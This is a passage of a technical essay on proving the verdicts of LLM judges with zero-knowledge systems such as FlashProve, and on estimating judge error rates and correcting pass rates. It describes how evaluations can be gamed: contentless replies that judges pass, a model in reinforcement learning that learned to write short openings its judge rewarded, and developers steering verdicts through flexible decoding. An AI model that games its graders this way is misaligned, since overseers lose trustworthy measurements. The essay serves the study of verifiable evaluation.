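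Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced that prover, FlashProve, on 2 November. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the proving work depends on that smaller number. The prover streams the weights from the host machine's memory, so it needs only one H100 and about 290 gigabytes of host memory.

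According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the speed depends heavily on how many requests the developer proves together:

| Requests proved together | Tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 24 | 111 |
| 64 (unreliable on a GPU with 80 gigabytes) | 123 |

Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to verify on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes the developer 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the same text through vLLM, a widely used inference program. Infobae reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

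Unlike Attestable, Anthropic published its code, so outsiders can check more than the speed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. The C++ verifier has no formal guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. The team also doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. The prover has no formal proof either. This matters less, because a faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a wrong verdict, though it could still leak secrets such as the hidden answer.

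### Hiding the prompt instead of the weights

As released, FlashProve hides the weights but requires the verifier to have the prompt and the reply. These privacy settings are wrong for most judges. With an open judge, the weights are public but the prompt contains the secret answer. The prover would have to take a commitment to the prompt and output a commitment to the verdict. A separate small proof would then show that the verdict was parsed and scored correctly.

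NanoZK already allows this, because it can keep the input private and show the verifier only a hash. But Wang's proof that the hashes reveal nothing assumes that the input is hard to guess, and a judge's prompt may not be. If everything in the prompt except a short answer is public, the hash must include a random number, as the other commitments in the full statement do. NanoZK hashes the input after the model has converted its tokens into lists of numbers, so the grader has to prove that conversion separately. zkAgent includes the conversion in its main proof.

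Checking the judge's proofs inside one outer proof may take longer than making them. A FlashProve proof takes 21 seconds to verify on a single thread, or roughly 60 billion instructions. At Airbender's speed on an H100, a zkVM would need about 48 minutes to prove that verification and nearly 17 days to prove 500 of them. A circuit built for this verifier would be much faster. If Attestable's figures hold up, its proofs are better suited to checking inside an outer proof, because the same estimate gives 3 to 12 hours for 500.

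Shared commitments avoid nesting the judge proofs inside another proof. The reader checks each judge proof directly, and a small scoring proof proves that the total follows from the committed verdicts. With FlashProve's figures, the reader of a 500-item evaluation would download about 9.4 gigabytes and spend about 2.4 hours checking.

### Proving 500 verdicts

Suppose an evaluation has 500 items. For each item, the judge reads a 200-token question, an 800-token answer and a 100-token rubric, then writes a 200-token verdict. That is 1,300 tokens per item and 650,000 in total.

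All 1,300 tokens count because the judge's verdict depends on everything it reads and the single pass covers both the prompt and the verdict. Counting only the verdicts would give 100,000 tokens and make the estimate six and a half times too low.

| System and model | Rate | Time for 650,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 126 hours |
| zkAgent, GPT-2 | 0.40 seconds per token | 72 hours |
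| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 62 hours |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B, one long text | 53 tokens a second | 3.4 hours |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B, four shorter texts | 77 tokens a second | 2.3 hours |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 111 tokens a second | 1.6 hours |

The table can't be used to rank the systems because the models differ so much. GPT-2 couldn't serve as a judge, since it accepts at most 1,024 tokens and is far too weak to mark essays. The larger models in the table have the shorter times, so advances in proving software and the choice of hardware evidently matter more than model size.

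The rates may also cover different tokens. FlashProve's rate of 111 tokens a second includes the prompt, since it comes from 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in 221 seconds. zkAgent's rate covers the whole transcript, and Attestable's almost certainly covers the whole text, because the company gives it for texts of a fixed length. DeepProve's could cover all tokens or only the generated ones. If it leaves out the prompt, the prover handles more than 86 tokens a minute, and the 126-hour estimate is too high.

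The 1.6-hour figure for FlashProve is hypothetical because FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request. If the evaluator limited answers to 500 tokens, each item would have 1,000 tokens and fit within that limit. The 500 items would then need 21 batches of up to 24 items, at 221 to 226 seconds per batch, or about 78 minutes in total. vLLM would need about a minute of GPU time for the same text.

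### The overhead compared with the candidate's proof

The developer has to prove the candidate model's run anyway, so what matters is how much the judge adds. Let T be the number of tokens in a run and c the proving time per token. The overhead is

(T_judge · c_judge) / (T_candidate · c_candidate).

In the example, the candidate model reads 200 tokens and writes 800, so T_candidate is 1,000 and T_judge is 1,300. These are some of the possible results:

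| Case | Judge's tokens | Candidate's tokens | Judge's time per token, relative to the candidate's | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and candidate of similar size | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Judge ten times as fast to prove | 1,300 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Judge ten times as slow to prove | 1,300 | 1,000 | 10 | 13 |
| Candidate reasons for 10,000 tokens, which the grader deletes | 1,300 | 11,000 | 1 | 0.12 |
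| Judge reasons for 5,000 tokens before its verdict | 6,300 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.3 |

When the judge and the candidate model are similar in size, the judge more than doubles the total proving time, and a panel of three such judges would nearly quintuple it. But if the candidate model is large or reasons at length, even a judge of the same size adds little. The overhead is worst for a small candidate model, because evaluators would usually want a much larger model to grade it.

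### Long verdicts and small judges

Many current models reason for thousands of tokens before they answer, and a judge that does so is slow to prove. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per item, 500 items come to 3.15 million tokens, which take 16.5 hours to prove at 53 tokens a second and more than 25 days at 86 tokens a minute. FlashProve can't accept verdicts this long, but they fit within Attestable's limit of 16,000 tokens.

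Proving time per token can also rise with the length of the text. Each attention layer compares every token with every earlier token, so the number of softmax scores grows with the square of the length. Going from 1,300 to 6,300 tokens multiplies the tokens by about 5 and the scores by about 23. Softmax took more than half the proving time in Liang and colleagues' estimates for smaller models. Attestable's lower rate on its longest text is consistent with this.

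The proof has to cover every token the judge generated before the grade. If the developer could save time by supplying the judge's reasoning as an unproved hint, it could write reasoning that leads the judge to pass the answer, and then prove only that the judge outputs a pass given that reasoning.

An evaluator can instead ask for the grade without an explanation. The judge then outputs a single token, and the circuit only has to compare the scores for the allowed letters, so every verdict can be parsed. In the example, this reduces the tokens per item from 1,300 to 1,101, a saving of only 15%, because most of them are input. It may also make the judge less accurate.

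Using a smaller judge saves much more time. Some developers train models only for marking. Liu and colleagues' CompassVerifier, for example, checks a reply against a reference answer. A marking model can also output a number instead of text, which removes the verdict tokens and the parser. Within one proof system, proving time should fall roughly in line with the number of parameters the model uses per token, but this doesn't hold across systems. Liang and colleagues' estimates for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters work out at 9 to 12 tokens a second, about a tenth of FlashProve's speed on a model that uses 17 billion per token. At that rate, a small judge would take 14 to 21 hours for the 500 items, so a developer could currently prove a large judge's verdicts in less time than a small one's by choosing a faster system.

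### Whether a quantised judge gives the same verdicts

Nearly all of these systems prove that a quantised copy of the judge was run correctly. The copy needs to give the same verdicts as the original, because the evaluator may have tested the original, and published research on the judge's accuracy probably refers to the original too.

FlashProve provides some evidence on how closely a copy follows its original. Its prover runs a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers checked 192 replies the model had written with ordinary floating-point arithmetic against the integer version. No reply matched the integer version's preferred token at every position.

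This mismatch matters less for a judge, because its replies can differ in wording and still reach the same grade. If the ordinary and integer versions disagreed on 1% of tokens, a 200-token verdict would match word for word only about 13% of the time, though most of the grades might still agree. But because the wording can differ, the developer can't run the judge with ordinary software and prove those verdicts later. It has to produce the verdicts with the integer version from the start.

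None of the papers on these provers tests whether the proved judge gives the same grades as the original. They report perplexity or general accuracy, which are averages over many tokens, while a grade can depend on a single close choice. If the original judge gives "correct" a 51% probability and "incorrect" 49%, a small rounding error can reverse the grade, but the same error wouldn't change the grade of an answer that is clearly right or wrong.

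Without any cryptography, an evaluator can measure how much quantising an open judge changes its verdicts by running the original and the quantised copy on the same answers from other models. Suppose that, out of 500 answers, the copy rejects 14 that the original accepts and accepts 6 that the original rejects. The score then drops by 1.6 percentage points. The evaluator could publish that figure alongside the proved score, but it would be better to make the quantised copy the official judge and measure its accuracy directly.

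The evaluator should choose the 4-bit version of the judge before seeing any answers, as with any other part of the grader. Several people may publish 4-bit versions of the same open model (FlashProve used one from a third party), and each will grade some answers slightly more leniently than the others do.

FlashProve also has a more flexible setting, which accepts replies that don't always use the highest-scoring token. This helps customers check ordinary chatbot replies, but it is dangerous for grading. If "correct" and "incorrect" have nearly equal scores, both could pass the check, and the developer would choose the grade. With a long verdict, the developer could also pick favourable words throughout the reasoning to steer the judge towards the grade it wants. A proof of a judge's verdict should allow only the highest-scoring token.

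Proving floating-point arithmetic directly would avoid the quantised copy. Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, do this for double-precision numbers, and their method shrinks the circuits for activation functions by up to a thousand times. They tested it on small datasets of handwritten digits, faces and film-review sentences, a much smaller task than proving a language model with billions of parameters. Even with a floating-point proof, the original judge may not have one fixed verdict to reproduce. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, and a GPU can change that order with the number of requests it handles at once. The same judge can therefore give different verdicts on a close answer from one run to the next, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas the quantised copy, which uses integers, gives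 the same verdict every time.

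## How far a proved verdict can be trusted

A valid proof shows that the committed judge read the committed answer and produced the verdict "correct". It doesn't show that the answer is correct, because the proved statement doesn't compare the verdict with what a competent person would have said. Getting the same verdict every time doesn't show this either, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

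How far to trust the score depends on how accurate the judge is, who chose it, and whether the developer could have trained the candidate model to score well with it. An accurate judge can still pass bad answers from a model trained that way, and a judge picked by an honest auditor can still be poor at the subject.

### How often judges agree with people

A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. A bad judge can still agree with human graders most of the time. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but has a specificity of zero.

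Agreement between the judge and people also varies a lot with the question. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check AI-written text against its source documents and compared the verdicts with human labels on about 476 samples per question. The judge agreed with people 96.2% of the time on whether an attribution was present, but only 80.5% of the time on whether it was accurate. A prompt that told the judge to list the claims, check each one and combine the results raised agreement on accuracy to 88.1% without a second run.

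The prover already has the judge's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", but Qi and colleagues found that a narrow gap between them was of little use as a warning of error. GPT-4.1-mini gave its chosen verdict a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases on public benchmarks, and three Qwen 3.5 models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Contradictions between a judge's reasoning and its verdict were a better warning. On three questions, a score based mainly on these contradictions flagged 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of its errors.

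Letting the judge reason before its verdict often helps. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers and guessing scores 50%. The results for the model with 4 billion parameters were:

| Prompt | Hard conversations | Safety | Reasoning | Computation, relative to the plain prompt |
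|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| With a written rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | About 1.3 |
| With explicit reasoning | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The rubric did best on safety, where the judge has to apply a policy, and it also adds less computation to prove. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 46.6% on hard conversations and 48.1% on safety even with reasoning. A developer who picks a tiny judge to shorten the proof may prove verdicts that are no better than guesses.

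A judge that does well on a benchmark may not do as well on essays. Liu and colleagues excluded proofs, open-ended problems and numbers with unclear tolerances from the test set for their CompassVerifier judge. They also gave about 7% of the set a third label, "invalid", for cases such as flawed questions, wrong reference answers and cut-off replies. A judge that can only answer "pass" or "fail" has to give these cases one of those two labels.

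Some answers also need evidence that the judge doesn't have. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether a recommended dose matches current prescribing information. A judge that reads only a committed prompt can't look this up. A judge with tools could, and zkAgent shows how to prove the tool calls. But the survey compared five judges that gather evidence or check their work in steps, and found uneven gains.

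### Replies with no content

Some judges pass replies that contain no answer at all. Zhao and colleagues, who found that two open models often accepted a bare opening phrase, tried ten contentless replies, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. Each judge had the question and a reference answer, so every pass was an error. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the false-pass rates were:

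| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge, a model trained for marking | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A candidate model that wrote only such replies could earn a proved score of about 50% from Qwen2.5 72B. The open models did worst, and they are the only judges whose verdicts any developer can prove, because only the owners of the closed models have their weights. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer open models may do better. An evaluator can run the same test, which needs no cryptography, on any judge before committing to it.

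Retraining removed most of the problem. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary marking examples. Two open models trained on this mixture, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, marked at most 0.2% of the contentless replies as correct on the general-knowledge benchmark. On a second benchmark, the larger model still marked one of the replies as correct about 5% of the time.

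The retrained models still graded ordinary answers well. On 500 samples, the smaller one had a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 with human labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote was not a reliable defence and sometimes made things worse. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially.

### Verdicts that depend on the format

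An evaluator can ask a judge to mark each answer out of five or to pick the better of two answers, and the results can conflict. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) measured this on 580 questions with answers from a range of models. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the marks and the direct comparisons disagreed on 23.32% of pairs. Not all of these were reversals, because the count includes pairs that tied in only one format. In 15.22% of small groups of answers, the judge's comparisons contradicted each other, for example when it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

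Their remedy uses the judge's probabilities. For single answers, the judge marks out of 100, and the score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by probability. For pairs, the judge compares the answers in both orders, and the method adds up the probabilities. The two rates fell to 14.89% and 4.40%. In a proof, the weighted average would require a short sum over the judge's last layer instead of the verdict parser, while comparing a pair in both orders means proving two runs.

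The commitment to the grader stops a developer from switching formats after seeing the answers, but whoever designs the grader can still try both formats on earlier models and choose the one that gives higher scores.

Judges also react to names. Jayarao and colleagues told their 4-billion-parameter judge that an answer came from "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert". The judge's consistency under this change was 91.2% without explicit reasoning and 93.2% with it. These figures don't show whether the judge, itself a Qwen model, favoured its own name. The evaluator can leave names out of the prompt template and have the committed grader delete them from answers, but that wouldn't help if a judge favours the writing style of related models.

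### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true pass rate from the observed one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests.

Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes some correct answers and some wrong ones:

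p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = θ · (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85% passes 30% of a model's answers. The true rate is then

(0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.1875,

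or about 19%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 188 are correct, and the judge passes 178 of them. It also passes 15% of the 812 wrong ones, which is 122. Together they make the 300 passes, so about two in five passes are mistakes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. The judge in the example overrates models that get less than 75% of answers right and underrates those that get more. A model that gets 95% right would score 91%. The measured gap between two models would also be 80% of the true gap.

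The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, and the correction becomes unreliable as the denominator approaches 0. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than random guessing.

In a safety test, the judge usually looks for bad behaviour, so sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Low sensitivity therefore makes the developer's model look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in AI agents that handle transactions. At that sensitivity, a reported fault rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the specificity. At the same sensitivity, a proved claim that a model gave harmful advice on 2% of prompts could mean a true rate of 10%, even if the judge never flags a harmless answer.

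In one part of the study, the judge flagged nothing, so the formula had only a rate of 0% to scale up. *Catching One in Five* concludes that readers can't use a reported rate of 0% to put any limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

### How wide the interval becomes

Nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly. An evaluator estimates them from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have labelled as correct or wrong and that the judge has also marked. With n test answers, m₁ correct calibration answers and m₀ wrong ones, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

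[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The first term comes from the test, the second from the uncertain specificity and the third from the uncertain sensitivity. Dividing by the square of a number below 1 makes all three larger.

Suppose the test in the example had 1,000 items and the evaluator measured the judge on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 22%, but the uncertainty in those rates widens it to about 11% to 27%. Lee and colleagues add small-sample adjustments that would lower both ends by about a percentage point.

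Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, because most of this model's answers are wrong. If the judge's true specificity were 80%, the corrected rate would be 13%, and at 90% it would be 24%. At 70% it would be zero, because a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers gives a score of 30% to a model that is always wrong.

The evaluator should therefore label more wrong answers than correct ones. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the split, which here gives about 160 wrong and 40 correct. The table compares this with other ways to use 200 human labels, for a true rate of 18.75% and 1,000 judged answers:

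| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's raw pass rate, with no labels | 30% | ±2.8 |
| Corrected rate, 100 correct and 100 wrong answers | 19% | ±8.0 |
| Corrected rate, 40 correct and 160 wrong answers | 19% | ±6.8 |
| Human labels on a random 200 of the model's answers, without the judge | 19% | ±5.4 |
| Human labels on those 200, combined with the judge's verdicts | 19% | ±4.2 |

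The raw rate has the narrowest margin, but the true rate is far outside it. A bigger problem for a proved judge is that 200 human labels alone give a better estimate than the same labels used to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues also found this with real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. None of the seven judges they tested there would have given a more precise estimate than human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini would have on an easier benchmark. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for it to beat human labels at any true rate.

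The combined method in the last row, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the whole test. Suppose people pass 20% of the 200 sampled answers, while the judge passes 32% of the sample and 30% of the whole test. The sample looks slightly easier than the test, so the estimate falls to 20% + 0.5 · (30% − 32%) = 19%. The factor of 0.5 depends on how well the judge agrees with people, and it falls to zero for a useless judge.

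Comparisons between models need even more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled rows for each side of a comparison, and the corrected interval for the difference included zero. When the paper allowed for an error of five percentage points in each pass rate, differences of 2 and 7 points could change sign, but a difference of 17 points could not.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, uses mechanical checks for violations that software can detect and a judge only for the rest. It reports the uncorrected result as the main one and the corrected result as a sensitivity analysis. A proved evaluation could do the same, because the proof establishes the uncorrected total, while the correction depends on labels a reader may not accept.

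### Error rates that don't carry over

An evaluator would save a lot of labelling by measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every candidate model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the models differ in how often they are right, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers don't depend on which model wrote them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on a similar assumption, which it calls "plausible but untested". It measured GPT-5.4 on 164 labelled pairs of peer-review comments, found a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, some of a kind missing from the labelled set.

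*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper measures judge quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction for judge error. On biology questions, the Gemma 4 judge scored 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. On maths questions, it scored 0.67 and 0.64.

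In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures, was:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
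| Human labels for each model, combined with the verdicts | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction made the ranking more wrong and gave a confident interval around the wrong answer. Only the combined method put the right model ahead, and it exaggerated the lead. Attestable says it can prove runs of Gemma 4 31B, so an evaluator could well choose that model as a judge. The Gemma judge underrated Gemma 3 about as much as the unrelated Mistral judge did, so at least in this case it didn't favour a model from its own family.

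Two subjects and two candidate models can't show how common this is, and Fiedler doesn't claim it is universal. But an evaluator can't rule it out without labelling some answers from each model, which uses up much of the saving. He recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when they are poor or far apart.

### Fitting a candidate to a known judge

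A judge's error rates can also shift because the developer trained the candidate model against it. This is easy to do by accident, since many developers use a judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem with contentless replies in such a run, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The model in training stopped solving problems and wrote openings of fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge kept rewarding.

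If that judge had also graded a proved evaluation with hidden answers, the score would have been high and the proof valid, and no reader could have seen the replies. The standard correction wouldn't have helped, because it uses the judge's specificity measured on ordinary wrong answers, and the model had learned to write the wrong answers that the judge passes.

Much milder fitting can also spoil the correction. Suppose the judge's specificity is 85% on the calibration answers but 75% on the candidate's, because the candidate has learned to make its wrong answers sound more convincing. If the judge passes 30% of the candidate's answers, the published correction gives an estimate of 19% correct, but the true rate is 7%.

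If the evaluator names the judge only after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer can't deliberately fit the model to that judge the first time the evaluator uses it. This doesn't help if the developer already trained with the same judge, or with one that makes similar mistakes. Different judges can share mistakes, as when the contentless replies worked on open models from two companies. A stronger check is to measure the judge's accuracy on the candidate's own answers.

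### Putting the calibration set in the proof

A developer can prove a judge's accuracy the same way it proves a score. The evaluator commits to a calibration set of M entries, each with a question, a rubric, an answer and a human label zⱼ, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The developer proves the judge's verdict sⱼ on every entry, using the same commitment h_g as in the main evaluation, so that a reader knows that the same judge produced both sets of verdicts. The proof then publishes four totals:

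| Total | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| M | Entries in the set | 200 |
| M₁ = Σ zⱼ | Correct answers | 100 |
| A = Σ zⱼsⱼ | Correct answers that the judge passed | 95 |
| B = Σ (1 − zⱼ)(1 − sⱼ) | Wrong answers that the judge failed | 85 |

The sensitivity is A/M₁ and the specificity is B/(M − M₁). Readers can do these divisions and the correction themselves, so the circuit doesn't have to. Most of the proving work is in the verdicts. Once they are proved, the totals take only a few constraints per entry. In a 500-item evaluation, 200 of these verdicts add about 40% to the judge's share of the proving.

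A proof is useful when the judge is secret or the labelled answers in the calibration set are confidential. If both the judge and the set are public, the evaluator needs no proof, because anyone can run the judge on the set.

Calibrating on the candidate's own answers takes less proving, because the main evaluation has already proved the verdicts:

1. The developer commits to all the answers and verdicts.
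2. Someone else draws 200 item numbers at random.
3. The developer opens those answers to the people who will label them, but keeps the verdicts closed, so that the verdicts can't influence the labels.
4. The labellers publish a commitment to their labels.
5. The developer proves the four totals from the committed labels and verdicts.

The extra circuit only opens commitments and adds numbers. The totals also include the human pass rate and the judge's pass rate on the sample, which the combined method needs. A developer who won't let the labellers see a sample can use only a separate calibration set, and readers then have to assume that the judge treats the candidate's answers like the ones in that set.

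### Who supplies the labels

The proof shows how often the judge agreed with the committed labels, and a developer that wrote both the answers and the labels could make that figure as high as it liked. Someone has to vouch for them:

| Who labels | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff | That they labelled honestly and didn't pick easy cases |
| Experts hired by an auditor | The auditor's independence and the experts' competence |
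| The makers of a public labelled data set | That the labels are right, that the answers resemble the candidate's, and that nobody trained the judge on them |
| Two groups that label separately | That they don't work together or share a mistake |

Labels assigned honestly can also be wrong. When Qi and colleagues gave their judge stricter instructions, its agreement with the existing labels on one question fell from 95.6% to 82.1%. They reviewed cases like these and found 67 samples with outdated labels. A judge can therefore agree with its labels because both reflect an outdated standard.

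A few wrong labels can noticeably change the corrected pass rate. Suppose five of the 100 answers labelled wrong in the example are really correct, and the judge passed them. The true specificity is then 85 out of 95, or 89%, and the corrected pass rate is 23% instead of 19%. Labelling each answer twice and publishing how often the labellers disagreed would give readers some idea of this error, although it wouldn't catch mistakes that both labellers made.

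Qualified people often disagree when grading essays and advice, so there may be no true pass rate. The evaluator can only say whose judgement the score is meant to predict, such as that of two practising doctors using a published rubric.

### Choosing the judge

A public judge suits most evaluations better than a secret one. Outsiders can test it on replies with no content, measure its error rates in their own subject and find faults that the evaluator missed. They can also inspect its weights, which matters because Gong and colleagues found in 2026 that committed hidden weights need not be a genuine model of the declared kind. The main argument for a secret judge is that developers can't train against it, but this holds only if they don't need the judge's weights to make the proof.

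An evaluator can get part of the same protection by publishing a list of ten open judges and drawing one at random after the developer has committed to the candidate's weights. The developer would then have to fit its model to all ten. This helps only to the extent that the judges make mistakes on different answers.

A panel of judges has the same limit. Suppose each of three judges passes 15% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, a majority passes only about 6%, but if they make the same mistakes, it still passes 15%. Running one judge three times is pointless, because the proved computation gives the same verdict each time. The evaluator should first measure how often the judges make the same mistakes on labelled answers, and add a second judge only if their errors differ enough to justify the extra proving.

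The choice of judge matters even if every proof is correct, and so does who makes it. Suppose a developer can choose among judges with a sensitivity of 95% and specificities between 80% and 90%. For a model with a true rate of 18.75%, the proved score is 26% with the strictest judge and 34% with the most lenient. An auditor has less reason to choose the lenient judge, but the developer may be paying the auditor, and the auditor may know little about the subject.

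Publishing the calibration totals makes the choice of judge less important, because the correction brings both 26% and 34% back to about 19%. The correction is only as good as the labels, so it is more important for an outsider to choose the labellers than to choose the judge. A developer could reasonably propose an open judge if an outsider draws the sample and hires the labellers.

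## Grading by disclosure, re-execution or attested hardware

Proving a judge's verdicts with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the judge. A developer can avoid that work by proving only the candidate model's answers. To support the grades, it can publish the answers, let others repeat the grading, or run the grader on hardware that signs its results. These methods take far less computing, but they either reveal the answers to someone or require readers to trust an additional party.

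### Publishing the answers

When a developer publishes the proved answers, anyone can grade them with any string matcher, test suite or judge model, so readers don't have to trust the developer's grader. Grading 500 essays with an open judge model takes about a minute of GPU time.

If the model reasons before it answers, the developer can also publish only the text the grader would have read, and the proof can cover the rule that deletes the reasoning. The reasoning is probably the part a competitor would most like to copy.

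Sometimes even the final answers have to stay secret. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the most important evidence is the model's successful answers, which no responsible developer would post online. Answers to a confidential test often reveal its questions, and developers can train on leaked questions. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey which found that 42% of the benchmarking papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers sent their questions to a service that could train on them. The survey put the total at about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. Competitors could also use published answers to copy the model. A few hundred short answers would probably add little to a rival's training data, but a large set of long ones might help.

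### Opening a random sample

An auditor can use a random sample to find faults in a proved grader, and the same kind of sample can replace the proof of grading. The developer still commits to every answer and score and proves that the scores add up to the published total, but need not prove any individual grade.

Suppose a developer has marked 20 wrong answers as correct in a test of 1,000 items, which raises its score by two percentage points. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives the probability that a sample contains at least one false record:

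P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the share of false records and k is the sample size. With p = 0.02 and k = 100, P is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Raising P to 95% takes a sample of 149 items. The formula is an approximation for samples that are small relative to the test. This sample is a tenth of the test, so the exact probability is slightly higher, at 88%.

The number of samples needed to detect a given rate of false grades hardly depends on the size of the test, which makes sampling useful for large tests. In Cankaya's example, an inspector who samples 3,200 of an AI company's computing records has a 96% chance of catching the company if it falsifies one record in a thousand. Few evaluations need that much precision, since one false grade in a thousand moves the score by a tenth of a point.

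If the developer opens the sample to the public, readers can also use it to estimate the score. If 60 of 100 opened answers are right, the model's true score is 60%, give or take about ten points, regardless of the grades the developer reported. An evaluator with a hazardous or confidential test would show the sample only to an auditor.

If the grader is a string comparison, the auditor can easily interpret a mismatch between the reported grade and a rerun, because the comparison gives the same result on every computer. A judge model can give a different verdict on a close answer when it is rerun, even if the original grade was reported correctly, so a developer who reported a false grade could attribute the mismatch to the GPU. To rule out that explanation, the auditor has to be able to repeat the judge's run exactly.

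### Repeating a judge's run bit for bit

In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with showing in September 2025 that most of the apparent randomness in models that always pick the highest-scoring token comes from the batch size, the number of requests a GPU handles together.

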